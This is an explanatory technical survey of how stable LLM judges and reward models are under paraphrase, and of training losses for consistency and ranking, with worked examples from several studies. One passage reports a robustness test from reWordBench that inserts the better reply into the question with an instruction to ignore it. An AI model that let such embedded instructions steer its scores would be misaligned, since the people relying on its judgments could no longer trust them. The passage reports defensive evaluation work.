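### Why the studies disagree about the size of the problem

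**Sampled and deterministic scores.** Suppose a judge has a 60 percent probability of answering "yes" with one wording and 40 percent with another. If it always gives its most probable answer, its answers always match when the wording is the same and never match when the wording differs, so rewording lowers agreement by 100 percentage points. If it samples its answers, two runs agree 52 percent of the time with the same wording ($0.6^2 + 0.4^2$) and 48 percent of the time with different wordings ($2 \times 0.6 \times 0.4$), so rewording seems to lower agreement by only 4 points. The underlying probability of "yes" changes by 20 percentage points in both cases.

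A modest change can look like a complete reversal in a test at zero temperature and negligible in a noisy test. Bellibatlu and colleagues saw noise reduce the apparent effect of rewording when they ran Claude Haiku 4.5 inside software for AI agents instead of calling it directly. On coherence, its agreement across wordings fell from 79 to 56 percent, but its agreement on identical prompts fell further, from nearly 100 to 68 percent. The gap between the two, which measures the effect of rewording, therefore shrank from 21 to 12 points even though the judge had become less reliable.

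Expected values avoid both problems. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* uses them, which may be one reason it found that Qwen 3.6-27B's ratings barely changed when critiques were reworded, even before fine-tuning.

**Raw agreement and kappa.** Kappa corrects for chance agreement, so it can be low even when raw agreement is high. Suppose two wordings of a question each get "yes" for 90 percent of items, and the answers match on 88 percent. Chance alone would produce 82 percent agreement, so kappa is $(0.88 - 0.82)/(1 - 0.82)$, or 0.33. The choice between these measures could explain part of the difference between the low kappas in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* and the mostly small losses that Bellibatlu and colleagues report.

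**Rewording the item or the instructions.** New instructions can make a judge stricter about everything, but if they lowered every score by 0.1, the ranking would stay the same. Rewording a single argument changes only that argument's score, so even a small change can alter its rank. Tests that reword the item, like Oesterheld's, are therefore more relevant to someone who uses one fixed prompt to score arguments by many writers.

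**Light and heavy rewriting.** Oesterheld's rewrites change only a few words, whereas the prompts in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* share on average only 38 percent of their combined vocabulary. Some of these prompts may also differ slightly in meaning. One version asks whether a reply is "understandable", and another whether it is "clear and easy to comprehend". A difficult but intelligible reply could deserve a "yes" to the first and a "no" to the second. Such differences probably explain some of the instability, but the human annotators' higher agreement suggests that they don't explain most of it.

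The paper reports that more similar prompts didn't produce more similar scores. However, the prompts' automatically measured similarity only ranged from about 0.92 to 0.95, so a relationship would be hard to detect.

Several of the studies rely heavily on older models such as GPT-4o, so they may overstate how unstable current models are under rewording. But GPT-4.1 Nano's consistency and the uneven results within the Qwen3 family suggest that model strength explains only part of the differences between studies. The choice of measure and the number of possible answers probably matter at least as much.

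### Logical consistency is a different test

A model can also contradict itself across questions that mean different things. Cooper and colleagues test for this with ACCoRD (Assessment of Consistency in Conceptual Reasoning Domains), which covers the same kind of subject matter as LMCA. It asks models for probabilities or preferences and checks whether the answers fit together. For example, the probability that robots improve product quality must be at least as high as the probability that they improve quality and lower costs:

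$$P(A) \geq P(A \text{ and } B)$$

Models generated nearly 14,000 such constraints of 18 types, and an automated pipeline checked them. Cooper and colleagues also approved 567 of them by hand and use only those for their published scores. A score of 100 means perfect consistency, and 0 means no better than random guessing. In August 2026, the best models were still well below 100.

A model is stable under paraphrase if it gives the same answer to equivalent questions. Most logical constraints relate answers to different questions, so a model can meet either requirement without the other. A model that gives $A$ a probability of 0.4 and "$A$ and $B$" a probability of 0.6, however the questions are worded, is stable but breaks the rule that "$A$ and $B$" can't be more probable than $A$. Another model might give 0.4 and 0.2 with one wording and 0.7 and 0.3 with another, which follows the rule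 both times but is sensitive to wording.

The LessWrong commenter's own research is closer to ACCoRD than to a paraphrase test. It compares answers to "Which of A or B is more Y?" and "Which of A or B is less Y?", and the commenter describes their consistency as surprisingly low. These questions should get opposite answers, so a model could fail by overlooking the word "less" even if it handles ordinary rewording well.

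Constraints on probabilities don't automatically apply to plausibility scores. Adding a claim to a statement can never make the statement more probable, but a second good reason can strengthen an argument, so a judge could be right to score the longer argument higher.

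## How the consistency and ranking losses work

More capable models aren't reliably more stable, so another option is to train a model specifically to give stable, well-ordered scores. Training adjusts a network's internal numbers, called weights, to minimize a loss, which measures how far the outputs are from what the trainers want. Freedman and colleagues add a consistency loss and a ranking loss to the main loss that trains their base score model.

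### From prompt to score

The model scores argument $a$ for claim $c$ in three steps:

$$f(c, a, r) = f_{\text{reg}}\big(f_{\text{LLM}}(g(c, a, r))\big)$$

First, $g$ writes the prompt. It inserts the claim and the argument into a fixed text that asks how compelling a case the argument makes, and $r$ determines whether the text says "in favour of" or "against". Next, $f_{\text{LLM}}$ (Qwen3-8B in the main experiments) turns the prompt into an embedding, the list of numbers that represents what the model has read. Finally, a small network called the regression head turns the embedding into a score. The head has one hidden layer of 256 units and ends with the sigmoid function,

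$$\sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

which converts any number $z$ to one between 0 and 1. An input of 0 becomes 0.5 and an input of 2 becomes 0.88, but no input gives exactly 0 or 1.

The prompt still tells the model to reply with a percentage, but the base score model never writes one.

### The two training phases

An untrained head gives meaningless scores, so Freedman and colleagues start by priming it. They prompt Qwen3-8B for a percentage score for each training argument, then train the head to reproduce these scores by minimising the squared error. Qwen3-8B's weights stay fixed, so the head can only learn to use information already in the embedding. After priming, the head's scores roughly match the prompted ones, including their mistakes. This phase includes no information about which texts state the same argument.

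The second phase uses claims with known labels. At each step, the model scores all the arguments for and against a claim, and a fixed formula combines the scores into a claim strength $\hat{v}$. The verdict loss, which Freedman and colleagues call the semantic loss, is

$$L_{\text{verdict}} = (\hat{v} - v)^2$$

where $v$ is 1 for a true claim, 0 for a false one and 0.5 for an uncertain one. The formula is differentiable, so the training software can calculate how a small change in each base score would affect the error, and then how to change the weights. Nobody has to decide what any individual argument should score.

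The drawback is that many different sets of scores give the same claim strength. With one argument on each side, only the difference between the two scores matters. A supporting argument at 0.9 and an attacking one at 0.5 give the same strength as 0.6 and 0.2. The verdict loss can therefore be low even if the individual scores are strange, which is a reason to add losses that apply to the scores themselves:

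$$L = L_{\text{verdict}} + \lambda_{\text{rank}} L_{\text{rank}} + \lambda_{\text{con}} L_{\text{con}}$$

The two $\lambda$s control how much the extra losses count.

| Setting in the second phase | Value |
|---|---|
| Weight of the ranking loss, $\lambda_{\text{rank}}$ | 1 |
| Weight of the consistency loss, $\lambda_{\text{con}}$ | 1 |
| Ranking margin, $m$ | 0.1 |
| Passes through the training claims | 1 |
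| Learning rate | 0.0001 |
| LoRA rank | 8 |

LoRA (low-rank adaptation) reduces the computing resources needed to train a large model. It keeps the original weights fixed and adds a small trainable correction to each chosen weight matrix. For a matrix with 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, a rank-8 correction has 64,000 trainable numbers instead of 16 million. In the second phase, these corrections change Qwen3-8B's embeddings while training continues on the head.

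The two extra losses increased the time for this phase from 10 minutes to about 20 on three A100 graphics processors. Freedman and colleagues didn't have the resources for a broad search for the best settings, so they chose most of them by estimation and convention. Other weights or margins might work better.

### The consistency loss

The consistency loss is the variance of the scores within a paraphrase group:

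$$L_{\text{con}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(t_i - \bar{t})^2$$

Training needs the gradient, which is how fast the loss rises as each score rises. Changing $t_i$ also changes the mean $\bar{t}$, but this second effect cancels out because the distances from the mean add up to zero. That leaves

$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{con}}}{\partial t_i} = \frac{2}{n}(t_i - \bar{t})$$

Training moves each score against its gradient, which brings it toward the mean in proportion to its distance from the mean.

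The three wordings of the robot argument at the start had scores of 0.80, 0.78 and 0.55, with a mean of 0.71. Here is one update with a step size of 0.5, applied directly to the scores:

| Score | Distance from mean | Gradient | New score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.09 | 0.060 | 0.770 |
| 0.78 | 0.07 | 0.047 | 0.757 |
| 0.55 | −0.16 | −0.107 | 0.603 |

Every distance shrinks by a third, so the variance falls from 0.0129 to 0.0057. The mean stays at 0.71, whether or not that is a good score for the argument. If the right score were 0.80, the update would improve the third score but make the first two worse.

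Real training changes the scores indirectly, by updating the model's weights, and this has two effects. First, the sigmoid is flatter where its output is near 0 or 1, so extreme scores are harder to move. In this example, the score of 0.55 would move the most, and the mean would drift up slightly. Second, the same weights produce the scores of all other arguments, so those scores change too.

### The ranking loss

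The ranking loss applies to a list of arguments in order of strength, with the strongest first. For $n$ arguments with scores $t_1, \dots, t_n$,

$$L_{\text{rank}} = \frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}\max\big(0,\; m - (t_i - t_j)\big)$$

The stronger argument in each pair should outscore the weaker one by at least the margin $m$. If it does, the pair adds nothing to the loss. Otherwise, the pair adds the amount by which the gap falls short of $m$. The fraction in front turns the sum into an average over all pairs.

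Suppose A, B, C and D are four arguments in order from strongest to weakest, and the model scores them 0.80, 0.55, 0.60 and 0.30. The model wrongly scores C above B.

| Pair | Gap | Penalty with $m = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.25 | 0 |
| A and C | 0.20 | 0 |
| A and D | 0.50 | 0 |
| B and C | −0.05 | 0.15 |
| B and D | 0.25 | 0 |
| C and D | 0.30 | 0 |

The loss is 0.15/6, or 0.025. Its gradient is −1/6 for B, 1/6 for C and zero for A and D. A step of size 0.3 raises B to 0.60 and lowers C to 0.55. They are now in the right order, but the gap is only 0.05, so the loss is still 0.008. A second step moves them to 0.65 and 0.50, which brings the loss to zero.

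For the loss to be zero, each argument must outscore the next by at least 0.1. The total span is the sum of these three gaps:

$$t_A - t_D = (t_A - t_B) + (t_B - t_C) + (t_C - t_D) \geq 3m = 0.3$$

The ranking loss therefore prevents the model from squeezing all four scores into a very narrow range, but it doesn't require a wider spread than this minimum. Scores of 0.65, 0.55, 0.45 and 0.35 have zero loss, as do 0.95, 0.85, 0.75 and 0.65, so the loss doesn't determine the overall level of the scores either.

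The margin is the same for every pair, regardless of how much the arguments differ in strength. If a list contains one excellent argument and three almost equally poor ones, the loss still penalizes gaps smaller than 0.1 between the poor ones.

### The training data

The 2,330 paraphrase groups cover 284 claims, or about eight arguments per claim. Qwen3-8B wrote the original arguments, but each group contains only GPT-5's three rewordings. If the model scored each rewording 0.8 and the original 0.6, the consistency loss would still be zero. This is a weakness because, in use, the system mostly scores Qwen3-8B's wording.

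The ranking loss uses the 493 lists of four arguments whose order Claude Sonnet 4.5 recovered twice. Of these, 164 contain only supporting arguments and 329 contain only attacking ones, so only the verdict loss compares reasons for a claim with reasons against it.

At each step on the main data, the training program also randomly draws examples for the consistency and ranking losses. If it draws one paraphrase group and one ranked list per claim, training on 1,000 claims would use about 35 percent of the groups and 87 percent of the lists. One version of the model trains on GPT-5's arguments for 499 claims, which would use about 19 percent of the groups and 64 percent of the lists.

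### How each loss can fail alone

The consistency loss alone doesn't prevent the model from giving every argument the same score. The regression head can easily produce this result, because the embedding no longer affects the score if all the weights in the head's last layer are zero.

Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) saw this kind of failure in *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models*. They trained MedGemma-4B, a medical model that answers questions about images, to give the same answer to reworded versions of a yes/no question about a chest X-ray, such as "Is there pleural effusion?" and "Is pleural fluid present?" At first, they used only a consistency loss, hoping the model would settle on the right answers. Within one pass through the data, it was answering "Yes" to every question, and its accuracy had fallen to chance.

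They fixed this by adding a second loss that penalised wrong answers to the same pairs of questions. With equal weights on the two losses, accuracy stayed above 80 percent throughout training. In preliminary experiments, a lower weight on this second loss risked a partial collapse, while a higher weight reduced the gain in consistency.

The ranking loss has the opposite weakness. Each argument in a list appears in only one wording, so the loss doesn't penalise a model for scoring a different wording much higher or lower. It could also increase inconsistency. If the model meets the margins by moving every score 1.5 times as far from 0.5, the differences between wordings also grow by a factor of 1.5, and their variance more than doubles.

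### Do the two losses correct each other?

Each loss can counteract a failure that the other allows. If a model gives all four arguments in a list the same score, every pair falls short by 0.1, so the ranking loss is 0.1. Its gradients are −1/2, −1/6, 1/6 and 1/2, which push the scores apart. The consistency loss has a gradient of zero here, so it doesn't offset this push. But it penalises the model for separating arguments by a feature of their wording that a paraphrase would change.

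The consistency and ranking losses use separate texts, so both can be zero even if the model can't tell one ordinary argument from another. The paraphrase groups contain ordinary arguments, whereas the ranked lists include some that GPT-5 made weak on purpose. A model could reach zero on both losses by giving every ordinary argument 0.7 and giving progressively more obvious failures 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4. If both losses were zero on the same texts, each argument would have the same score in all its wordings, and arguments next to each other in strength would score at least 0.1 apart.

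The verdict loss makes this outcome less likely, because if all ordinary arguments had the same score, the model could distinguish true claims from false ones only by the number of arguments on each side.

A stricter design would reword the arguments in the ranked lists and require every wording of a stronger argument to outscore every wording of a weaker one. Four arguments in three wordings each would give 12 texts and 54 comparisons. This would directly penalise rewordings that reverse the order, but any paraphrase that changed an argument's strength would do more harm.

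Equal weights also don't give the losses equal influence. When a pair misses the margin, the ranking loss applies a gradient of size 1/6 to each of its two scores, however small the shortfall. In a group of three, the consistency loss applies a gradient that large only to a score at least 0.25 from the mean. The ranking loss will therefore often dominate until the gaps are large enough to meet the margin, after which it has no effect. The consistency loss continues to act, but its gradient shrinks as the scores converge.

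The verdict loss can also conflict with the ranking loss. For a true claim, the verdict loss is lowest when every argument against it scores close to 0. But if four of those arguments are ranked, the ranking loss can only be zero if the strongest scores at least 0.3. This conflict may be useful, because there can be respectable arguments against a true claim, and a model trained only on verdicts would learn to score them close to 0.

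### Where the losses come from

Li, Chen and Van Durme (2019), in *Learning to Rank for Plausible Plausibility*, argued for a margin loss when a model has to choose the more plausible of several statements. The usual choice was log-loss, which converts the raw scores to probabilities and penalises a low probability for the correct answer. For two statements whose raw scores differ by $d$ in the right direction, it is

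$$L_{\text{log}} = \log(1 + e^{-d})$$

This loss gets smaller as $d$ grows but never reaches zero, so it keeps pushing the scores apart. At $d = 0.2$, the better statement has a probability of 0.55. At $d = 4.6$, the probability is 0.99 and the push is small. A margin loss with a margin of 0.2 would stop pushing at $d = 0.2$.

Li and colleagues objected that log-loss drives scores to 0 or 1 even when several statements are reasonably plausible. They trained the language model BERT with each loss and compared the scores. The table shows the scores for one premise, "I just stopped where I was." The scores for each premise add up to 1.

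| Statement | Log-loss | Margin loss |
|---|---|---|
| I stopped in my tracks. | 0.919 | 0.568 |
| I stopped running right where I was. | 0.081 | 0.358 |
| I continued on my way. | almost 0 | 0.074 |

The second statement could easily be true, since the person may have been running. The margin loss gives it a middling score, which seems more sensible.

The margin loss had little effect on accuracy. The two losses did about equally well on two datasets made from sentence pairs with inference labels. On COPA, a set of questions about likely causes and effects, the margin loss raised accuracy from 73.4 to 75.4 percent, but that is 10 more correct answers out of 500 and could be chance. A better reason to use the margin loss is that it gives more reasonable scores, which matters for a base score model because its scores are used in a further calculation.

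However, the full objective that Freedman and colleagues use still has some pull towards 0 and 1. The verdict loss has a target of 1 for true claims and 0 for false claims, and reaching these targets would require extreme scores. This pull weakens as the claim strength approaches its target, because the error is squared.

Margins from different studies aren't directly comparable, because they depend on the scale of the scores. On COPA, Li and colleagues used a margin of 0.37 between raw scores that could take any value. That margin would be impossible for lists of four with scores between 0 and 1, because the scores would have to span 1.11. *Pre-training Is (Almost) All You Need* (2020) later used the same kind of loss for four sets of multiple-choice commonsense questions.

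Opitz (2019), in *Argumentative Relation Classification as Plausibility Ranking*, applied margin ranking to arguments. The task was to decide whether one statement supports or attacks another. Opitz joined the two statements with different connecting words and trained a model to score the more natural text higher. One pair was "Use of marijuana causes chronic bronchitis and airflow obstruction" and "Cannabis does not need to be smoked to receive its potential health benefits". Joining them with "Admittedly" sounds more natural than joining them with "Additionally", which suggests that the second statement attacks the first.

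Opitz chose ranking over classification because plausibility comes in degrees, and a ranking model only has to rank one text above the other. On student essays with the surrounding text removed, the best version raised macro F1, a measure of accuracy that counts both classes equally, from 57.3 to 63.8. But both texts in each comparison contain the same two statements, so the model learns which connecting word fits, not which argument is stronger. The base score model, by contrast, takes as input whether an argument supports or attacks the claim.

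Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021) proposed an early consistency loss for language models in *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*. They gave BERT and similar models differently worded sentences with the same missing word, such as "Homeland premiered on ..." and "Homeland originally aired on ...", and checked whether the answers matched. The answers often conflicted. One version of BERT gave the Dutch statesman Adriaan Pauw's birthplace as Amsterdam, Madagascar or Luxembourg, depending on the wording.

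Training a model directly to give the same top answer is difficult, because the top answer changes in jumps and so provides no useful gradient. Elazar and colleagues instead compared the probabilities that the model gave to all the candidate answers. For two wordings with probability distributions $Q_1$ and $Q_2$, their loss is

$$D_{\text{KL}}(Q_1 \,\|\, Q_2) + D_{\text{KL}}(Q_2 \,\|\, Q_1)$$

where the KL divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how much one distribution differs from another. The loss is zero only if the two distributions are identical. A base score is a single number, so its variance can play the same role.

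They trained BERT with both this loss and its ordinary task of filling in missing words, using sentences about only three kinds of facts. They then tested the model on 25 other kinds.

| Training | Accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| None (original BERT) | 45.6% | 58.2% |
| Both losses | 47.4% | 64.0% |
| Missing-word loss only | 46.9% | 60.9% |
| Consistency loss only | 16.9% | 80.8% |

With the consistency loss alone, the model became much more consistent but lost most of its factual knowledge. Its accuracy fell below the 24.4 percent it would have got by always giving the most common answer for each kind of fact. Combining the consistency loss with the missing-word loss worked better, but nearly half of the gain in consistency also appeared without the consistency loss. The missing-word loss worked better on the reworded sentences than on Wikipedia text. This is some evidence for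 applying a consistency loss and the loss that counteracts it to the same texts, which the base score model doesn't do.

When Elazar and colleagues trained their more consistent model further to answer questions about passages, it did no better than ordinary BERT, even on paraphrased questions. They had hoped that greater consistency would also help with other tasks.

### Training on paraphrased copies instead

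A simpler method is to add paraphrases to the training data with the same labels as the originals. *reWordBench* (2025) compares this with an explicit penalty for reward models, which score a chatbot's replies so that training can favour the better ones. If $t$ is the score of the original reply, $\tilde{t}$ the score of its paraphrase and $s$ the human rating, the two losses are

$$\text{copies:}\quad (t - s)^2 + (\tilde{t} - s)^2$$

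$$\text{penalty:}\quad (t - s)^2 + \alpha\,(t - \tilde{t})^2$$

The first loss contains no separate term for consistency, but it still favours equal scores. We can rewrite it as

$$(t - s)^2 + (\tilde{t} - s)^2 = 2\left(\frac{t + \tilde{t}}{2} - s\right)^2 + \frac{1}{2}(t - \tilde{t})^2$$

The last term is a consistency penalty with a fixed weight of 1/2. Adding the penalty explicitly lets researchers choose its weight, and *reWordBench* mostly uses $\alpha = 10$. More generally, the average squared error over $n$ copies is the squared error of their mean score plus the variance of their scores. This variance is the consistency loss of Freedman and colleagues, with a weight of 1.

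But training on copies requires a correct score $s$ for each argument, which the base score model doesn't have. Freedman and colleagues could have added reworded arguments to the main training data and kept the claim's label. This would only have encouraged similar claim strengths, since other scores could have offset a lower score for one argument. An explicit penalty needs only texts that state the same argument, without a label.

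Yang, Dong and colleagues (2022) proved in *Sample Efficiency of Data Augmentation Consistency Regularization* that, for linear regression, the explicit penalty makes better use of limited data than training on altered copies does. The penalty still had an advantage when some altered copies should have had a different label, and it also did better in experiments with image classifiers.

Results with language models are less clear. In *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, Sadrieh (2026) trained four Llama and Qwen models on many tasks, using several phrasings of each task's instructions. Mixing the phrasings alone usually gave the highest accuracy, but didn't reliably make the answers to individual examples more stable. An explicit consistency penalty did best on every measure for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model and poorly for the other three.

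Sadrieh also compared the gradients from different phrasings of the same examples. In a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, at least two phrasings had gradients with opposite signs for 57 percent of the weights, and averaging the gradients shrank them by about a fifth. This may be why putting all phrasings of an example into the same training step did worse than shuffling them. A consistency loss has to put different wordings into the same step because it compares their scores.

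To reduce the conflict, Sadrieh chose the dominant direction for each weight and averaged only the gradients that agreed with it. This roughly halved the variation between phrasings in the two small models but had no advantage in the two larger ones. The larger models were trained with LoRA, which the base score model also uses.

A consistency loss may also add little if the main loss already trains the model to treat equivalent texts alike. *Why Agent Caching Fails and How to Fix It* (2026) tested this with a classifier that sorts users' requests by what they want. Adding a consistency loss left consistency almost unchanged on one dataset (89.4 to 89.0 percent) and lowered it on another (66.5 to 58.8 percent). The paper attributes this to the classifier's ordinary training, which already gives requests of the same type similar embeddings. The test also used crude changes, such as deleting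 or swapping words, which could have altered the meaning. The verdict loss doesn't directly train the base score model to treat reworded arguments alike, so a consistency loss has more to add there.

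## Whether training makes scores more stable and better ordered

Freedman and colleagues tested their base score models on 150 paraphrase groups and 149 ranked lists, all about claims they had kept out of training. The typical deviations in this table are the square roots of the inconsistency figures.

| Source of the scores | Inconsistency | Typical deviation | Rank agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
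| Qwen3-8B, prompted for a percentage | 0.013 | 0.114 | 0.878 |
| Verdict loss, trained on Qwen3-8B's arguments | 0.007 | 0.084 | 0.525 |
| The same, plus consistency and ranking losses | 0.005 | 0.071 | 0.944 |
| Verdict loss, trained on GPT-5's arguments | 0.008 | 0.089 | 0.709 |
| The same, plus consistency and ranking losses | 0.006 | 0.077 | 0.921 |

A model could get a rank agreement of 0.525 by ordering 78 of the 149 lists perfectly and guessing on the rest. It would need about 131 perfect lists to reach 0.878 and 141 to reach 0.944.

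Most of the gain in stability came without a consistency loss. For the model trained on Qwen3-8B's arguments, inconsistency fell by 0.008 in total, and 0.006 of that drop came before Freedman and colleagues added the two extra losses. For the model trained on GPT-5's arguments, 0.005 of the 0.007 drop came before they added them. These figures are rounded to three decimals, but even with the largest possible rounding error, more than half of each drop came without the extra losses.

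Both models ranked arguments much worse than the prompted model when trained only on the verdict loss, but better than it when trained with the two extra losses as well.

### Why the verdict loss might damage the order

Freedman and colleagues suggest that the drop in rank agreement may partly come from noise in their synthetic data. If they mean noise in the test lists, it can't explain much of the drop, because the prompted model reached 0.878 on the same lists.

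The model may instead have learned to base its scores more on whether the claim is likely to be true and less on the argument. If it already predicts that the claim about robots and product quality is probably true, it can get a low verdict loss by giving every supporting argument a high score and every attacking argument a low one, regardless of their content. The verdict loss gives no signal about which of two supporting arguments is better.

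This shortcut would explain both results. The wordings in a paraphrase group share a claim and a side, as do the four arguments in a ranked list, so the scores within each group would be nearly the same. Small irrelevant influences, such as length, could then decide the order of the ranked arguments. For example, if 80 percent of the score came from the claim and 20 percent from the argument, the change from rewording and the gap between a strong and a weak argument would both shrink to a fifth of their previous size.

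Freedman and colleagues didn't test this explanation. One could test it by replacing each argument with an irrelevant sentence and checking whether the score drops. If it doesn't, the model is mostly scoring the claim.

The model trained on GPT-5's arguments kept more of the original order (0.709 against 0.525). GPT-5 also wrote the ranked lists, so their style may have been closer to that model's training data. The model also trained on only half as many claims, so the verdict loss had less opportunity to disrupt the order.

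### Other explanations for the improvement

Freedman and colleagues always added the consistency and ranking losses together, so their results don't show what either does alone. The ranking loss probably restored the order, since only that loss compares arguments of different strength. The further drop in inconsistency might come from the consistency loss, or the ranking loss might have taught the model to rely more on content. The consistency loss might also have a larger effect than the table shows, if the ranking loss partly cancelled it by pushing scores apart. Testing each loss alone on both sets of arguments would take four more runs of the second training phase, at about 20 minutes each on the same hardware.

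They also don't report the spread of the scores. Inconsistency would fall from 0.013 to 0.005 if the prompted model's scores shrank to 62 percent of their range. The ranking loss partly guards against this by penalizing gaps smaller than 0.1, but this may not be enough. Four scores exactly 0.1 apart have a variance of 0.0125, and an inconsistency of 0.005 is 40 percent of that. If the prompted model typically scores a list 0.90, 0.75, 0.50 and 0.20, the variance is 0.070, and its inconsistency of 0.013 is only 18 percent of that. The prompted model would then be more stable than the trained one, relative to the spread of its scores.

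The most informative comparison would be between a model's inconsistency and the spread of its scores for arguments on the same side of the same claim. Using the spread across all arguments could be misleading. A model that mainly judges the claim would score the two sides very differently, so its overall spread would be large and its normalised inconsistency would look low.

Another problem is that Freedman and colleagues made the test items by the same method as the training items. A model trained on GPT-5's ranked lists can learn how GPT-5 writes when asked for a weak argument. This could explain the rise from 0.878 to 0.944, since the prompted model had no such training, but not the fall to 0.525, because the models trained with that loss alone were never given ranked lists. Freedman and colleagues leave comparisons with human judgments to future work.

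The paraphrase test has the same weakness, because a model's scores could become stable across GPT-5's usual rewordings but still change when a person rewords the argument.

Finally, the prompted model wrote out percentages, while the trained models produced continuous scores. Rounding alone explains little of the difference, since rounding to the nearest ten percentage points would add a variance of about $0.1^2/12$, or 0.0008. But a written score can also jump between two distant values when the model is almost equally likely to write either, which could add much more variance. If the software sampled the percentages, some of the 0.013 is also due to chance.

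Priming the regression head on the prompted percentages could remove much of this variation by itself. When similar embeddings are paired with very different percentages, the head can do no better than output something near their average. A model that has only been primed would therefore be a fairer baseline than the prompted one. Freedman and colleagues report the accuracy of such models' verdicts, but not their inconsistency or rank agreement. Their results show that scores became more stable without a consistency loss, but they don't show that the verdict loss caused this.

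Comparing models with and without the extra losses avoids this last problem, because both produce continuous scores and went through priming. This comparison is therefore the best evidence that the two losses together improve the ordering, at least for the kind of lists GPT-5 writes. Freedman and colleagues give no margin of error for these results, which come from one underlying model. They repeated their training with Gemma 4 E4B, but report only the accuracy of its verdicts.

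### Training on expert ratings

*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* describes fine-tuning Qwen 3.6-27B on the expert ratings in LMCA, the dataset of rated critiques, which is a more direct approach than training on verdicts. The model answers with a single digit from 0 to 9, and its score is the average of the ten digits, weighted by the probability it assigns to each.

They could have trained this expected value to match the expert's rating. But then a model could get a middling score by putting half its probability on 0 and half on 9. They instead trained the whole distribution to match a bell curve around the expert's rating. If $\mu$ is the rating on the 0-to-9 scale, the target probability of digit $k$ is

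$$q(k) = \frac{e^{-(k-\mu)^2/2\sigma^2}}{\sum_{j=0}^{9} e^{-(j-\mu)^2/2\sigma^2}}$$

where $\sigma$ sets the width of the curve. For a rating of 6 and a width of 1, the target is about 40 percent on 6, 24 percent each on 5 and 7, and 5 percent each on 4 and 8.

This target could also help with stability, although it contains no consistency loss. If rewording moves 10 percentage points of probability from a score of 0 to a score of 9, the expected value rises by 0.9, compared with only 0.1 for the same move from 5 to 6.

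Rewording hardly changed the model's ratings before or after fine-tuning, so there was little instability for training to remove. The researchers show this in a plot but don't report the variance, so it is hard to compare with the figures from Freedman and colleagues.

Training improved the ordering. The data was split into training and test critiques in five different ways, and the weighted ranking error on the test critiques fell every time. On average, training closed about half the gap between the original model and Claude Opus 4.8. The improvement also held on the rewritten critiques, so the model hadn't just memorised the wording of its training data.

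Most of the improvement came from recognising bad critiques. In one test set, experts rated 100 critiques at 0.1 or below. The original model's scores were stable under rewording, but it often rated these critiques far too high, giving the 58 model-written ones an average of 0.72 and the 42 human-written ones an average of 0.62. It rated 29 percent of the model-written critiques and 10 percent of the human-written ones at 0.9 or above. After training, the model rated none of them that high.

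The researchers suggest that the model may have rated model-written text highly because of its fluent or confident style. The stability of its scores under rewording is some evidence against this, but only if the rewrites changed the style. The researchers acknowledge that some superficial cues survive rewording. Judge models had also filtered the model-written critiques, which would favour the kind of bad critique that such judges overrate.

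Translating the critiques into Mandarin gave less clear results. Ratings were generally similar to those of the English originals, with more noise, but in two of the five divisions the trained model ranked the translations worse than the original model did. The researchers thought they might have stopped training too early, so they trained for longer on one division:

| Ranking error on test critiques | Original model | 3 passes | 12 passes |
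|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.1106 | 0.0758 | 0.0532 |
| Mandarin | 0.0980 | 0.0835 | 0.0547 |

After 12 passes, the model ranked the translations almost as well as the English texts, even though it had trained on fewer critiques (262 instead of 343). But this experiment used a division where the error had already fallen after three passes, not one of the two where training had made the Mandarin results worse. Longer training may well fix those two, but this experiment doesn't test that.

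The contrast with the base score models suggests that ordering depends on whether the training data contains information about individual arguments. Training on expert ratings, which assess individual arguments, improved the order without a ranking loss, while training on verdict labels, which don't, made it worse. However, the models and test data differ too much for a firm conclusion. The study also can't show whether a consistency loss would help a less stable model.

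### Penalising reward models for inconsistency

The reward models in *reWordBench* had more room for improvement. The researchers tested ten leading reward models on an existing benchmark, after changing its questions and replies in 28 ways that should not affect which of two replies is better. Swapping the formatting of the final answers between right and wrong solutions to maths problems could reduce accuracy from over 95 percent to 73 percent. Of the seven models that score replies directly, the most accurate on the original benchmark was no longer the most accurate under 18 of the 28 changes.

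The researchers then trained a reward model with the penalty described earlier, $\alpha(t - \tilde{t})^2$, setting $\alpha = 10$. For comparison, they trained one model in the ordinary way and another with the paraphrases as extra training examples. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each model lost when the texts changed.

| Type of question | Change | Ordinary training | Paraphrased copies | Penalty |
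|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Paraphrase | 5.0 | 3.1 | 1.4 |
| Chat | Other | 15.9 | 12.7 | 8.3 |
| Difficult chat | Paraphrase | 6.6 | 6.8 | 6.4 |
| Difficult chat | Other | 17.1 | 13.3 | 8.9 |
| Safety | Paraphrase | 11.8 | 2.4 | 3.9 |
| Safety | Other | 9.1 | 7.4 | 5.8 |
| Reasoning | Paraphrase | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.5 |
| Reasoning | Other | 21.9 | 19.3 | 16.6 |

The penalty helped less reliably with paraphrases than with changes that were not in its training data, such as typos, added quotation marks and irrelevant text at the end. Each of these unseen changes caused a smaller loss with the penalty than with training on paraphrased copies. On paraphrases, the penalty clearly did best only for ordinary chat. Training on paraphrased copies did better on safety questions, and the penalty did slightly worse than ordinary training on reasoning questions.

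Another change inserts the better reply into the question, with an instruction to ignore it. This has little to do with paraphrasing, but the model still became more robust to it as the researchers increased the penalty strength $\alpha$. A strong penalty may teach the model to rely less on surface features in general.

These results measure how often the better reply gets the higher score, so a model can't improve them merely by using a narrower range of scores, as it could with the results for the base score models. But a model that starts with lower accuracy has less accuracy to lose when the texts are changed, and the penalty lowered accuracy on the original texts by between 1.7 points (reasoning) and 5.7 points (safety). On the changed texts, accuracy was 3 to 4 points higher than with ordinary training for three of the four types of question. It was about 2 points lower for safety,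 where the loss on the original texts outweighed the gain in robustness. The training data contained no examples specifically about safety.

### Whether stable reward scores select better replies

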